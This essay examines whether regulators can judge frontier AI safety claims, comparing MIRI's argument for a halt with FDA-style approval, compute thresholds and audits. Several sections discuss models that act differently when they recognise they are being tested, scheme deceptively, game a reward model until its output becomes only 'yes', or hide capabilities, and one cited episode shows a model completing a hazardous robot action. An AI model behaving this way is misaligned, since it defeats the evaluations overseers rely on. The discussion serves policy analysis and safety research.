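# Can any regulator judge the safety of advanced AI, or is a halt the only rule that would work?

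## What it would mean to judge AI safety claims legibly and correctly

AI regulation consists of the laws, standards and inspections that governments use to try to limit harm from AI systems. Much of the recent effort concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, which a few companies build. Several of these companies hope to build superintelligence, AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. A developer that wants to release a model makes safety claims, which are claims that the model cannot or will not cause a specific harm, and someone has to decide whether to believe them.

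People who agree that advanced AI is dangerous disagree about whether a government could ever judge its safety. In *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policy requests and responses* (2023), Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) doubted that companies or regulators could evaluate progress on alignment (the property that an AI system pursues the goals its developers and users intend), and he asked for an indefinite pause. LawAI, a legal research institute, presents nearly the opposite course under the name *Radical Optionality*. Governments would avoid overregulating now and build the institutions, information channels and legal powers they would need to regulate competently later. Two people could hold these opposing views and agree on how dangerous AI is, but they would still disagree about whether a public body could learn to tell a safe system from an unsafe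 one in time.

### Legible and correct

Regulation can succeed in two senses, and it can succeed in one while failing in the other. It is legible when regulated parties, the courts and the public can understand, predict and check its rules and decisions. It is correct when its decisions stop unsafe systems and let safe ones through.

The political sense of "legible" comes from James Scott, who used it for what a state can see of its own territory, such as mapped land and registered surnames. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, applies the idea to frontier models. She thinks governments can barely see them because the models have no fixed use, nobody understands scientifically why they work, and companies build them behind trade secrecy. She proposes a national register that only the government would read, which would make models legible to officials.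 Here, the word also covers whether outsiders can follow what the officials then decide.

A compute threshold is an example of a rule that is legible but not correct. It is a legal limit based on the amount of computation used in training, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). A developer can calculate this amount before training starts, and a court can check it afterwards. But the amount of computation is only loosely related to danger. *Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed proposal for licensing frontier models, lists as one of its main difficulties that a threshold may also cover safe models. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) shows that a threshold can also miss dangerous ones. It cites a drug-discovery model far too small to reach a threshold set for frontier models. Running on its researchers' own server, the model took under six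 hours to generate 40,000 molecules that met a chosen criterion for toxicity, and the nerve agent VX was among its designs.

A regulator's decision can also be correct without being legible. Suppose an inspector spends a month inside a company under a non-disclosure agreement, reads the training records and rightly concludes that the model should not be released. The regulator then publishes a one-line refusal. A rival developer cannot learn from it what to avoid, and the public cannot tell whether it was based on evidence or a grudge. Some of this secrecy is hard to avoid entirely. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that many details relevant to safety are legitimately confidential and take expert judgment to interpret. They propose that auditors publish summaries or redacted reports and show the full text to company boards and, in some cases, regulators.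 But if the inspector's judgment later got worse, nobody outside would notice, and legibility matters largely because it lets people find out when a regulator is no longer correct.

### Procedure, capability, propensity

How hard it is for a regulator to be correct depends on what it has to judge. The easiest thing to judge is whether a developer followed a procedure, such as running the tests it had promised or reporting an incident on time, because past actions leave records and witnesses. Even so, a determined company could fool an auditor. Brundage and colleagues grade audits on four levels of assurance and consider the top two not yet feasible. An auditor could rule out serious deception only at the highest level. A company can also follow a poor procedure exactly. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review that drew on more than 100 experts, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026)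 found no established mechanism for validating a developer's pre-release decision that the remaining risk is acceptable.

A capability claim is about what a system can or cannot do, for instance that it cannot help a novice make a biological weapon. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) uses a definition from philosophers, under which a system has a capability exactly when it would reliably succeed at the task if it "tried", which differs from succeeding on a given occasion. Reliable success therefore shows that a model has a capability, but even a hundred failures don't show that it lacks one, because a better prompt or an extra tool might have let it succeed. The claims a regulator wants to hear are all claims that a system lacks a capability. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) gives the example of a system that supplied bomb-making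 instructions when users asked in Morse code, a flaw discovered only after release. It concludes that current tests cannot yet rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour. Still, a sceptical outsider with enough access can always search again, and a longer search that finds nothing is stronger evidence than a short one.

That comfort largely disappears when a claim is about propensity, meaning what a system would choose to do, including when nobody is testing it. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) observes that evaluation has concentrated on capabilities, and shows that systems with similar abilities but different tendencies, such as different levels of risk aversion, perform differently in predictable ways. A model's internal workings might reveal such tendencies, but *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) judges the present understanding of those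 workings too weak for rigorous safety evaluation. Testers therefore have to infer how a system would behave when nobody is testing it from how it behaves in tests.

This matters because models may not act the same way in both settings. Some show evaluation awareness, meaning they recognize that they are being tested, and this may change how they behave. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's tools for reading a model's internal states found signs of such recognition in about 16% of a test of destructive coding, compared with under 1% of real conversations. The paper then uses made-up figures to show how recognition could affect a verdict. In its example, a model schemes (acts deceptively towards hidden ends) in 5% of test runs, and the regulator tolerates 10% in actual use. If the test setting suppresses scheming by 20 percentage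 points, the rate in use is 5 + 20 = 25%, so the model passes the test even though it schemes at two and a half times the limit.

Running the test more often does not help, because Vishwarupe and colleagues prove that an average score cannot reveal a gap between a model's behavior in tests and in use. A model that misbehaves every time in one setting and never in the other scores 50% over an equal mix of the two, and so does a model that misbehaves half the time in both. Evaluators have to compare test-like and use-like conditions directly, though Vishwarupe and colleagues concede that for some tasks no defensible use-like condition exists. The problem can arise even without test awareness. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, found that measured flattery shifted by 24 percentage points depending on how users phrased a prompt.

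Researchers have not settled how much evaluation awareness matters in practice. In *SayDo* (2026), a benchmark in which models control robots in simulation, episodes where DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's reasoning showed suspicion of a test were unsafe 24% of the time, against 39% for the others, but the study found no systematic effect on outcomes. In one episode, the model's reasoning identified the scene as a simulated evaluation and refusal as possibly the right answer, but the model still went ahead with the hazardous pour. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews other experiments, in which the effects vary in size and even in direction from model to model. Propensity tests therefore provide some information, but a regulator does not know how far to correct a score for evaluation awareness, or in which direction.

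### Four tools and two errors

Governments have four main tools, listed here from weakest to strongest. Disclosure requires a developer to tell the state or the public what it has built and how it tested it, but nobody has to agree with the contents. In a third-party audit, a body other than the developer or the state checks the developer's claims. Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (2023) points out that such audits can spare the government a large increase in its own capacity if officials oversee the auditors. Under approval regulation, a firm must test its product and get the regulator's consent before the next step, as makers of drugs and aircraft must in the United States. A halt stops the development of more capable general AI, though existing systems may stay in use.

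That ranking orders the tools by how much they let the state stop. The amount of judgment the state needs to use them rises up to approval, where an official must sign a statement that a particular system is safe enough, and then falls. Officials who enforce a halt have to find out who is training what, which may be very hard, but they never have to decide whether a given model is safe. This understandably draws people to a halt if they have lost hope that the state can make that decision.

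Approval usually rests on a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. What a regulator must judge depends on how the top-level claim is worded. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) separates absolute claims, such as that a system is acceptably safe for summarising documents in approved workplaces, from marginal claims, such as that it is at least as safe as the version already in service. Marginal claims are easier to support, but a long chain of them shows only that the latest version is at least as safe as the first.

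A regulator can err by approving an unsafe system (a false approval) or by refusing a safe one (a false refusal). Bengio and colleagues describe a related problem of timing, which they call the evidence dilemma. A government that acts early may entrench measures that do not work, but one that waits for conclusive data may leave society exposed in the meantime.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 20 of every 100 systems developers submit are unsafe, and that the regulator's test wrongly fails 5% of the safe ones. The regulator then refuses 4 of the 80 safe systems and approves 76. If the test catches 90% of the unsafe systems, the regulator also approves the 2 it misses, so 2 of the 78 approved systems are unsafe, about 2.6%. If the test catches only 50%, the regulator approves 10 unsafe systems, and the share is 10 of 86, about 11.6%.

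Regulators approve more than one system. If a share *p* of approved systems is unsafe, the chance that *n* independent approvals include at least one unsafe system is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For ten approvals, this is about 23% with the better test and 71% with the worse one. For comparison, the table also includes two extremes, a regulator that approves everything and a halt that holds.

| Rule (per 100 submissions) | Unsafe systems approved | Safe systems refused | Unsafe share of approvals | At least one unsafe in ten approvals |
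|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve everything | 20 | 0 | 20% | 89% |
| Test catches 50% | 10 | 4 | 11.6% | 71% |
| Test catches 90% | 2 | 4 | 2.6% | 23% |
| Halt | 0 | 80 | no approvals | no approvals |

To bring the ten-approval figure down to 1%, the test would have to catch about 99.6% of unsafe systems. The result also depends on what share of systems are unsafe to begin with. Someone who expects nearly every system close to superintelligence to be unsafe might put that share at 90 in 100. The same 90% test would then approve 9 unsafe systems and 9 or 10 safe ones, so about half of the approved systems would be unsafe.

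Whether 2.6% is acceptable depends on whether a mistake can be undone. If a regulator can recall the product and tighten the test, it can weigh the harm of false approvals against the harm of false refusals, and use each mistake to improve its next decision. If nobody can undo the failure, as might be true of losing control over a superintelligence, the regulator can't use what it learns to do better next time. The average across approvals then matters much less than the chance of even one failure, which rises with every approval as long as the test is imperfect. People who expect small failures early on will read the table as a reason to build a better test, while those who expect the first serious failure to be irreversible will focus on the bottom row.

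The arithmetic also assumes that errors are independent, and they may not be. Ten systems trained by similar methods could share a flaw that the test misses. If the errors were perfectly correlated, the chance of at least one unsafe approval would drop from 23% to 2.6%, but one unsafe approval would mean that all ten systems were unsafe.

Correlated errors are a bigger problem for the usual remedy, which is to add another test. A second, independent test that also catches 90% of unsafe systems would leave only 1% undetected and cut the unsafe share of approvals to about 0.3%, but add roughly four more false refusals. If both tests miss the same systems, perhaps because those systems recognise when they are being tested, the second adds no safety. The layered defences that Bengio and colleagues describe also depend on the layers failing independently. A regulator could not easily check for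 this independence, because measuring a test's catch rate requires systems already known to be unsafe. Researchers can train such systems on purpose, but a test that catches those might still miss one that became unsafe by accident.

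## MIRI's argument that no regulator could do it

Before hosting an AI safety summit in November 2023, the UK government asked seven companies to set out their safety policies in nine areas, including testing models for dangerous abilities and protecting them from theft. Nate Soares reviewed the answers for MIRI, with help from Matthew Gray. Soares thought most of the government's requests were fine, but none of the policies came close to adequate. He gave every company he reviewed an F, though he rated some much higher than others.

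Soares also listed what governments should be doing themselves. He left out technical alignment research because "I doubt that the relevant actors will be able to evaluate alignment progress", which he called a major roadblock for companies and regulators alike. An inspector with legal powers can make a company hand over what it knows, but if the company can't tell whether its own method works, the inspector can't learn that from the company.

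Soares said he might recommend making developers demonstrate that they understand a model before they build a more powerful one, but he mostly thought this not worth pursuing because a regulatory body would find it so difficult to carry out. He would probably drop the requirement if it interfered at all with stopping progress towards smarter-than-human AI and keeping it stopped for a very long time.

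The review contains a small example of the difficulty. Soares at first ranked Microsoft's policy above DeepMind's, but he changed his ranking after Gray, who had read them more closely, pointed out that DeepMind mentioned bioweapons while Microsoft never mentioned catastrophes. Gray also complained that the documents gave a reviewer little to judge. One company offered at most $15,000 to people who reported bugs and another offered $20,000, and he did not know whether the difference mattered. Soares and Gray shared most of their worries and still had trouble ranking written policies, which is much easier than working out what a model would do if nobody could stop it.

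### Why officials would fail

Soares had given his fuller reasoning a few days earlier in *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies*, posted under his forum username (So8res, 2023). He imagined that the world had somehow stopped AI progress and that officials had to decide who could proceed. In the version he thinks likely, one team tells them how rarely its AI says bad words, another has tests that supposedly show its AI can't deceive people yet, and a third plans to have a large bureaucracy of AIs solve alignment for it. Soares expects that officials could not tell which of these teams to let through.

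One reason is that companies applying for a licence would not give the regulator the right answer. He thinks it would be something like an admission that nobody knows what is going on inside these systems and that people must find out before going further, and an applicant has little reason to say so. The people who want to race ahead also have money, power and status. An official would find it socially hard to keep telling everyone "no" without being able to name the insight they were all missing.

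But Soares describes conditions under which officials might cope. Several teams would have to understand existing models well enough to write, by hand, small programs that do some of what AI now learns in training. They would also have to predict strange failures and have competing theories of how AI minds would work at larger scale. Officials could then listen to the scientific consensus and license the teams with the most promising theories. He calls this a difficult but plausibly solvable problem. His claim therefore applies only to regulators who lack a mature science of AI.

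He says the "bureaucratic legibility of plausible solutions" is missing. He means that officials cannot recognise a real solution, so he doubts that their decisions would be correct. He does not discuss the separate question of whether outsiders could follow those decisions.

### The argument in five premises

MIRI has spread its case over several documents, and it rests on five premises:

1. A misaligned superintelligence would be fatal to humanity. This is a premise about stakes.
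2. Nobody can yet verify that a system is aligned. This is a premise about knowledge.
3. A regulator must therefore rely on experts, who disagree with one another or have an interest in the answer. This is a premise about institutions, although the experts disagree partly because they lack knowledge.
4. There may be no second try, because the first serious failure could be the last. This is mostly about stakes, but it also includes a claim about knowledge, namely that tests in a laboratory cannot settle how a system will act once it has real power.
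5. Political compromise weakens rules before they take effect. This is a premise about institutions.

If nobody can verify alignment and the available advisers have conflicts of interest, a regulator that approves systems will sometimes approve an unsafe one. If one such mistake could be fatal and irreversible, the regulator must never make one. Political compromise makes things worse because it could leave even a regulator with good judgment only a weak law to enforce. A halt avoids most of these problems because it doesn't require anyone to approve systems as safe.

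The premise about second tries matters most, because a regulator could learn from early failures in systems too weak to do lasting harm. The premise about compromise matters less. Showing it to be false would not show that approval regulation can work, because even an uncompromised law would need someone to apply it.

### What MIRI has asked for

MIRI's public requests have been less uniform than this argument suggests. Malo Bourgon, its chief executive, gave the US Senate a written statement a month after the UK summit. Bourgon (2023) wrote in *U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum* that people have no real understanding of how current systems work, and that human extinction is the most likely result if developers build smarter-than-human AI before solving alignment. He wanted global checks to prevent such systems until there was a broad scientific consensus that it was safe to proceed.

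Yet he also asked for a new government office with the power to license frontier development, even though he heads an organisation that doubts regulators can judge the safety of advanced AI. In the meantime, companies would have to test their models for dangerous capabilities and report the results to a federal institute, which could stop development if the results pointed to a national security emergency. He also suggested a registry of advanced AI chips and public funding for evaluation research, perhaps through a third-party auditing regime. He pointed out that if companies only have to report the tests they choose to run, they can avoid bad results by not testing.

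In its January 2024 strategy update, MIRI moved policy and communications ahead of research and made an international agreement to halt progress its policy goal. In a footnote, MIRI conceded that regulators might have difficulty telling when it had become safe to move forward again. Another footnote recorded a dissent from a colleague, named only as Lisa, who thought that working out how to regulate using metrics was a priority for the next year or two. So at least one person at MIRI treated regulators' ignorance as a problem to start researching.

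By May MIRI had published a communications strategy for persuading major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. It worried that ordinary politics would reduce laws to "ineffective compromises", and argued that legislators would pass strong enough laws only if they understood the danger. Short of a shutdown, it asked governments and companies to build an "off-switch", the controls and procedures they would need to stop dangerous development quickly if they later chose to.

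Soares and MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025. A page of its online supplement, *Workable Plans Will Involve Telling AI Companies “No”*, warns governments against any plan that depends on the companies' consent, because the companies' leaders will probably oppose the right plans loudly.

Bourgon restated the position in May 2026 in the Clearer Thinking podcast episode *Could an international agreement protect us from dangerous AI?* He said developers suppress the bad behaviour they can detect, but cannot look inside a model to check whether they have fixed the cause. He thought coordination among companies would help but not be enough, and he favoured an agreement that began with the United States and China and capped the computation used in training. He did not want to stop existing chatbots or self-driving cars, and he admitted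 that it is hard to say where the danger begins. A halt therefore still requires officials to make one judgment about capability, where to set the limit, though they could set it low to leave a margin for error.

### Evaluations and actuaries

Soares doubted that anyone could evaluate alignment, but in the same review he asked governments for compute thresholds, central monitoring of chips, an indefinite stop to the development of better chips, and a plan for what to do at the brink. He also called model evaluations "at least harmless" and sometimes useful. Most of this is consistent with his doubt. Counting chips and computation doesn't require judging a model's goals, and MIRI's review valued evaluations mainly because they might make it obvious sooner that a shutdown was necessary, or slow the race a little.

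This amounts to trusting evaluations only when they find a problem. A regulator could work that way without ever certifying that a model is aligned. But it would gradually become a regulator that only says "no", a role Soares thinks officials would find socially hard to keep up.

His proposal for a panel of independent actuaries is harder to reconcile with the rest. The actuaries would estimate how much risk each company was imposing on everyone else, and their estimates would help decide whether the company could continue. In a purer version, each company would pay the people it endangered an insurance premium matching that risk. But estimating the chance that a company's model is dangerous requires some view of how far its alignment work has succeeded, and he doubts the relevant actors can evaluate that.

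Soares might answer that an actuary can charge for ignorance. An insurer who knows nothing about a building's wiring can charge more without finding out whether it is faulty. The premium for AI would then start very high and fall only as developers came to understand their models. This is coherent, but someone would still have to decide when understanding had improved. Soares also wanted actuaries who could appreciate the existential risks, so the result would depend heavily on who chose the panel.

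### How likely is the worst outcome?

The premise about stakes does not require certainty that superintelligence would go very badly. MIRI's chief executive, Bourgon, told Clearer Thinking that on some days he would put the chance at 75% or more, and on others at perhaps 25%. He considers both unacceptable, and compared the lower figure to boarding an aeroplane with a one-in-four chance of crashing.

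The better of the two invented tests in the earlier table catches 90% of unsafe systems. If 25% of the systems submitted to a regulator using that test are unsafe, about 3.4% of the systems it approves will be unsafe. If 75% of submissions are unsafe, the share rises to 24%. Even someone who rejects Bourgon's more pessimistic estimates entirely could find 3.4% far too high when a failure would kill everyone.

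A more direct objection is that MIRI misjudges what training produces. One comment under Soares's essay *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* argues that models clearly understand abstract ideas such as freedom, since developers can use written principles to steer their training. The commenter sees no evidence of a hidden agent inside the model that only pretends to comply. Soares thinks a good answer to a moral question mainly shows that an AI can predict what people want to hear. Models' current behaviour fits both accounts. It should probably lower one's confidence in the bleakest predictions, but a regulator could not base an approval on it.

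### Is checking easier than producing?

The best-known reply to the claim that nobody can verify alignment comes from Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who shares many of MIRI's fears. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), he responded to what he took to be Yudkowsky's argument that humans could not verify AI systems' contributions to alignment research. Christiano thought this was probably wrong and clearly overconfident. He wrote that verifying work is much easier than generating it in almost every field of research and development.

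In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, the researcher Matthew Barnett describes an argument that builds on this idea. According to this argument, people should be able to judge whether an AI slightly smarter than they are is behaving badly, and to correct it in training. That AI could then help them align a smarter one, and so on. If this works, a regulator would have trustworthy AI help at each step, so it would never have to judge a superintelligence unaided.

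Christiano's claim holds in familiar cases where the person checking knows exactly what a correct answer would look like. A reader can follow a proof that took its author ten years to find, and anyone with a calculator can confirm that two numbers multiply to give a third, however long it took to find them. But nobody has a comparable definition of a safe set of goals, and two systems can give identical answers on every test while pursuing different goals that lead them to act differently only when conditions change.

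Checking proposals can also be easier than producing them and still not be reliable enough to depend on. Suppose, with invented numbers, that researchers submit 100 proposals for aligning a system and only one would work. A reviewer always recognises the good one and spots 95% of the bad ones, so checking is far easier than producing. The reviewer still accepts about five bad proposals along with the good one, so roughly 83% of the accepted proposals would fail. Adding a second reviewer whose errors were independent of the first's would reduce this to about 20%, and a third would reduce it to about 1%.

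So even if Christiano is right about checking, a regulator could do badly with one reviewer and well with three. How well three would do depends on whether their errors are independent, and Soares's account gives some reason to doubt that, since all the reviewers lack a theory of how AI minds work. He also suspects that the pool contains no good proposals. If so, any proposal that gets through is bad, but three independent reviewers would nearly always reject all 100, and a regulator that listened to them would be right to refuse everyone.

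This remains an open problem among people who hope to use AI for alignment research. Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, surveys how that plan could fail, starting with problems of evaluation, including those that would arise even if the AI systems were not working against people. A regulator would have a harder time than these researchers because it would see less of the work, and the applicant would have a strong incentive to submit whatever looked most convincing.

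### Would failures show early?

Christiano says Yudkowsky conflates two claims. The first is that people must get alignment right on the first "critical" try, meaning the first time that failure would be irreversible. The second is that they can't learn anything useful from experiments and failures before then. Christiano accepts the first claim but rejects the second. He argues that researchers already have toy versions of alignment failures to study, and that they could investigate in advance how an AI might change its behaviour to look more aligned than it is. He also doubts that systems would hide their abilities until it was too late, because training constantly selects for impressive results and would weed out any system that held back.

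The comment under Soares's essay gives a first-hand example of learning from a small failure. The commenter's team had trained a language model to write text that scored well with a second model, which rated the text by answering yes-or-no questions about it. The word "yes" in the text made the second model more likely to answer "yes". The first model's text became a little more agreeable, then began every sentence with an affirmation, and finally consisted of nothing but "yes". Nobody was harmed, and the team could see what had gone wrong and try several repairs.

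But the commenter ranked the usual repair, stopping training before the collapse, as the worst of four. It leaves a model that the faulty reward has already shaped. An inspector who saw only this model might notice some extra agreeableness and pass it. An outsider testing the finished product could easily have learned nothing about a failure that taught the people who ran the training a lot.

Soares accepts that people learn from experiments but doubts that the lessons carry over to the case that matters. He writes that one might test whether Bob would be a safe dictator by first making him mock-dictator of a town. But Bob would know that the townspeople could still throw him out, so his good conduct there would be little evidence of what he would do with an army. Soares also points to Newton's mechanics, which passed a huge number of tests but would still fail anyone who used it to send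 cargo to distant planets at close to the speed of light.

The Newton example also helps his critics, because there were warnings. Soares notes that Mercury's orbit differed slightly from the theory's prediction. Someone who took that anomaly seriously would have known the theory was incomplete. But a regulator would have to refuse a profitable product because of an anomaly about that small, despite a long record of success.

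Christiano, whom some people cite as MIRI's opponent, agrees with more of its argument than they might expect. He thinks companies will probably be able to build valuable AI products without solving alignment, so they won't have to solve it until it is too late. In his view, this makes the institutional problem "vastly harder" but doesn't make the scientific problem much harder. A regulator is an institution, so his essay gives only limited reason to think one could cope. He also expects no clear warning before AI becomes dangerous, and says that the world's handling of COVID lowered his confidence that humanity would respond well to a new challenge.

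In *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk*, Barnett (2023) is more hopeful about governments. He finds no strong evidence that alignment is so hard that no "normal" amount of regulation could be enough. He expects AI to improve noticeably over years, which would give people time to study failures in individual models. If deception proved very hard to catch, he thinks researchers would demonstrate this and regulators would probably adapt. He gives a 60–90% chance that, before 2035, the United States will adopt sensible requirements for uncovering deception in the most powerful models. Such rules might require testers to question a model after altering its internal weights, or to have a separate "lie detector" model judge its answers. He does not claim that any of these methods is foolproof.

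Barnett and Bourgon disagree partly about who has to prove what. Barnett wants evidence that ordinary regulation would fail before he supports a worldwide halt, while Bourgon wants evidence that regulation would succeed, because he thinks even a risk approaching 10% is unacceptable when everyone bears it. Early failures could therefore give Barnett enough evidence to support improving the rules, but fall far short of what Bourgon would need before allowing a superintelligence. MIRI's communications strategy says that the capabilities MIRI fears most can't really be demonstrated until it is too late, although MIRI supports people who demonstrate their precursors.

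### Advisers and compromises

*Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk* claims that there are nearly as many theories of what AI safety should look like as there are AI safety theorists. It then describes a hypothetical small team that can't get permission to run a harmless interpretability experiment, while defence contractors and large AI companies get permission for theirs, perhaps because officials see those firms as national assets. On this view, a confused regulator's mistakes would consistently favour applicants whose requests were easy for the state to understand.

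Barnett answers that policymakers often, though not always, rely on well-informed experts. An official could also still make a decision when experts disagree, by treating the disagreement as a reason to refuse. Bourgon's test works this way. It requires a broad scientific consensus before going ahead, so the official applying it would not have to know which side was right. But the test gives dissenters something close to a veto, and someone would still have to decide whose dissent counted. Because expert opinion is so divided, the test would currently amount to a halt.

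Some of the evidence for MIRI's case against compromise comes from sceptics of a halt. Barnett worries more that governments will regulate AI badly than that they will ignore it. His example is a 1998 US copyright law that banned people from bypassing digital locks even when the copying itself was legal. Some argue that the ban discouraged cryptography research worldwide and did little to protect copyright. In a summary of its study of disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing, Stanford HAI likewise found that each might fail for technical or institutional reasons, and that some could make matters worse.

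None of this favours a halt over regulation, because a halt would face the same political obstacles. In his list of agreements with Yudkowsky, Christiano describes "don't build powerful AI systems" as a difficult policy problem that needs a kind of international coordination that has often failed even when the stakes were clear. Bourgon himself told the Senate that a halt would take unprecedented feats of coordination. MIRI hopes that leaders who understood the danger would stop bargaining over it, but such leaders might also fund and protect a competent regulator.

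A halt does have the advantage that people can see when someone weakens it. If a legislature raises a limit on computation tenfold, anyone can read the change in the law, whereas a licensing office can lower its standards case by case in confidential files.

### How a halt would end

Even if every premise holds, someone must eventually decide when the halt can end, and they will again face the problem of verifying alignment. In *AI Pause Regs Look Risky*, the economist Robin Hanson objects to the word "pause" for this reason. He sees little sign that people will soon get dramatically better at controlling AI, so rules that last as long as regulators are concerned could last a very long time. MIRI would see a downside in that, since its January 2024 update calls it an enormous tragedy if humanity never builds superintelligence.

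A halt might also slow the alignment research needed to lift it. *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* argues that alignment and capabilities are almost inseparable, and that before GPT-3 in 2020, alignment researchers had nothing like a general intelligence to study and mostly worked on theory. Soares agrees that the two are intertwined but draws the opposite conclusion. He expects that studying AI minds closely enough to align them would first show researchers how to make them more powerful, so alignment would always lag behind.

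Soares proposes leaving AI aside and making humans smarter instead, by enhancing their brains or emulating them on computers. MIRI's update suggests that this would largely avoid the problem of bureaucratic legibility, because the risks are far lower and the criteria for success much clearer. The commenter under Soares's essay objects that if people can't trust a complex mind until they have analysed its parts, they can't trust a person with an IQ above 300 either. Soares admits that uploading is "also fraught with peril", but expects its perils to be easier to overcome. A regulator would start with more experience of human minds than of artificial ones, but it has never had to approve a human mind far more capable than those of its own staff.

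## Drug-style approval before release

People who think officials could learn to judge advanced AI often point to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell new medicines. Kevin Hassett, an economic adviser to President Trump, describes a possible order under which companies would release new AI models only "after they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug" (Bloomberg Government, *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says*, 2026).

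The FDA already makes the kind of decision that Soares thinks AI officials would get wrong. A company that wants approval submits evidence about a drug that scientists may not fully understand, and the FDA decides whether to allow its sale.

### How the FDA approves a drug

Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, examine the comparison in detail. They stress that under approval regulation, the regulator both requires the tests and uses the results to decide whether to approve the product. Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard who has written a history of the FDA, notes in a preliminary version of the argument, *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2024), that the agency doesn't regulate everything this way and mostly inspects food without having to approve it first.

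A firm with a promising molecule tests it on animals, then must register it with the FDA before testing it on people. Phase I trials look for basic toxicity, usually in healthy volunteers. Phase II and III trials test whether the drug is safe and effective in patients. Officials see the results at roughly the same time as the firm, though in less detail. The firm then submits a large dossier of trial results and manufacturing data, and the agency decides whether to approve the drug. After approval, the FDA can order more trials, collect reports of harm, change the label or take the drug off the market.

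The agency can answer its question with these trials because four conditions are met. Every pill contains the same molecule, so what happens to one patient is evidence about the next. The firm proposes the drug for a named disease at a stated dose. Doctors can measure the outcome, and a control group shows what would have happened without the drug. In a hypothetical trial, 1,000 patients take a drug and 1,000 similar patients take a placebo. Liver damage occurs in 30 people in the first group and 10 in the second. Chance alone would produce a gap that large in fewer than one trial in 500. Officials can therefore attribute about 20 of the 30 cases to the drug, even if nobody knows how it harms the liver.

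That last point counts against Soares, who wants a mature science of AI minds before anyone issues licences. The FDA can often judge a drug without a full theory of how it works, because it can reliably measure the drug's effects and knows roughly which ones to look for. Carpenter and Ezell point out that the possible harms from a drug are infinite in theory but usually manageable in practice, and that researchers have studied some of the main dangers, such as liver damage, for decades.

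Approval also changes how firms behave. The regulator usually sets a higher standard than the firm would, so the firm tests more. Firms also earn more from new drugs than old ones, partly because of patents, so even a very profitable firm wants to stay on good terms with the agency that will judge its next product.

The agency has less leverage once a drug is on sale. Moore and Furberg, whom Carpenter and Ezell cite, studied drugs the FDA approved in 2008 and found that, five years later, firms had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to do follow-up studies. That is a discouraging precedent for approving AI models early and monitoring them closely afterwards.

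### Did the expertise follow the mandate?

The FDA gained these powers over time. The Pure Food and Drugs Act of 1906 let federal officials inspect medicines and remove bad ones from the market, but only after firms had begun selling them. In 1937 a company dissolved an antibacterial drug in diethylene glycol, a poison, and sold it without testing whether it was toxic. More than 100 people died. The next year Congress required firms to submit evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it. If officials raised no objection within a set period, normally 60 days, the firm could go ahead.

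Around 1960 thalidomide, a sedative sold in dozens of countries, caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies. The United States largely escaped because an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, kept telling the applicant that its safety data were inadequate. She had been doing so for about a year when doctors connected the drug to birth defects. In 1962 Congress passed the Kefauver-Harris Amendments, which required firms to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe. Firms also now needed the FDA's explicit approval before selling a drug, whereas previously they could sell it if the agency didn't object in time.

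Supporters of an AI regulator can reasonably read this as an example of an agency gaining expertise after it received its mandate. In 1906 the agency could only act against bad medicines already on sale. Two generations later it was judging complex clinical trials, and much of the data it had learned from existed because the agency had required it. Carpenter and Ezell also describe how its experience later changed the way it approves drugs.

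But the expertise came only partly from the mandate. According to Carpenter and Ezell, the FDA's development depended heavily on progress in pharmacology, statistics and the study of clinical trials, and work at the National Cancer Institute was critical to its use of phased trials. Some of the basic methods existed before the laws. A simple animal test would have shown in 1937 that the solvent was poisonous, and researchers were running randomised trials in the 1940s, well before Congress demanded proof of effectiveness. The laws made every firm use methods that a few scientists already had, and those methods then improved with experience.

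This suggests that a mandate would help more with some AI safety claims than with others. Testers already have imperfect ways to measure many capabilities, and a law could make every developer use them and pay for better ones. Nobody has an equivalent of the animal test for checking propensity claims. A legal requirement would give developers a strong reason to look for one but couldn't guarantee they would find it.

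Even a regulator as experienced as the FDA relies on indirect measures. In some areas of medicine, it now approves most or all new drugs based on "surrogate endpoints", which are early signs, such as a shrinking tumour, that stand in for longer survival. Researchers can check a surrogate by following patients to see how long they live. An AI regulator would also need surrogates, perhaps how often a model deceives people in tests. But it could not check whether a low rate of deception in tests predicts good behaviour in a system powerful enough to take over, unless some such systems had already tried to do so.

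The FDA's powers also grew after disasters. Carpenter and Ezell credit "particular regulatory crises", together with the scientific advances, for the reforms of the 1930s and 1962. The country survived the hundred deaths of 1937 and changed the law within a year. If the first AI disaster were one we couldn't recover from, there would be no chance to change the law afterward. Carpenter and Ezell accept this as a problem for learning by experiment, since the most severe risks could create conditions "from which it is hard to escape".

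Thalidomide is a more hopeful precedent because the United States learned mostly from harm that happened elsewhere. AI regulators might likewise learn from small incidents or from failures in another country. How much they learned would depend on whether a small failure resembles the one that matters, which Christiano and Soares disagree about. The resemblance was close with drugs, because the next poisonous solvent would have harmed people in much the same way as the last.

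### Which conditions frontier models meet

Carpenter and Ezell list the conditions that approval regulation relies on and ask whether frontier AI satisfies them. They leave open that approval could work later, since policy or changes in the industry might create conditions missing today.

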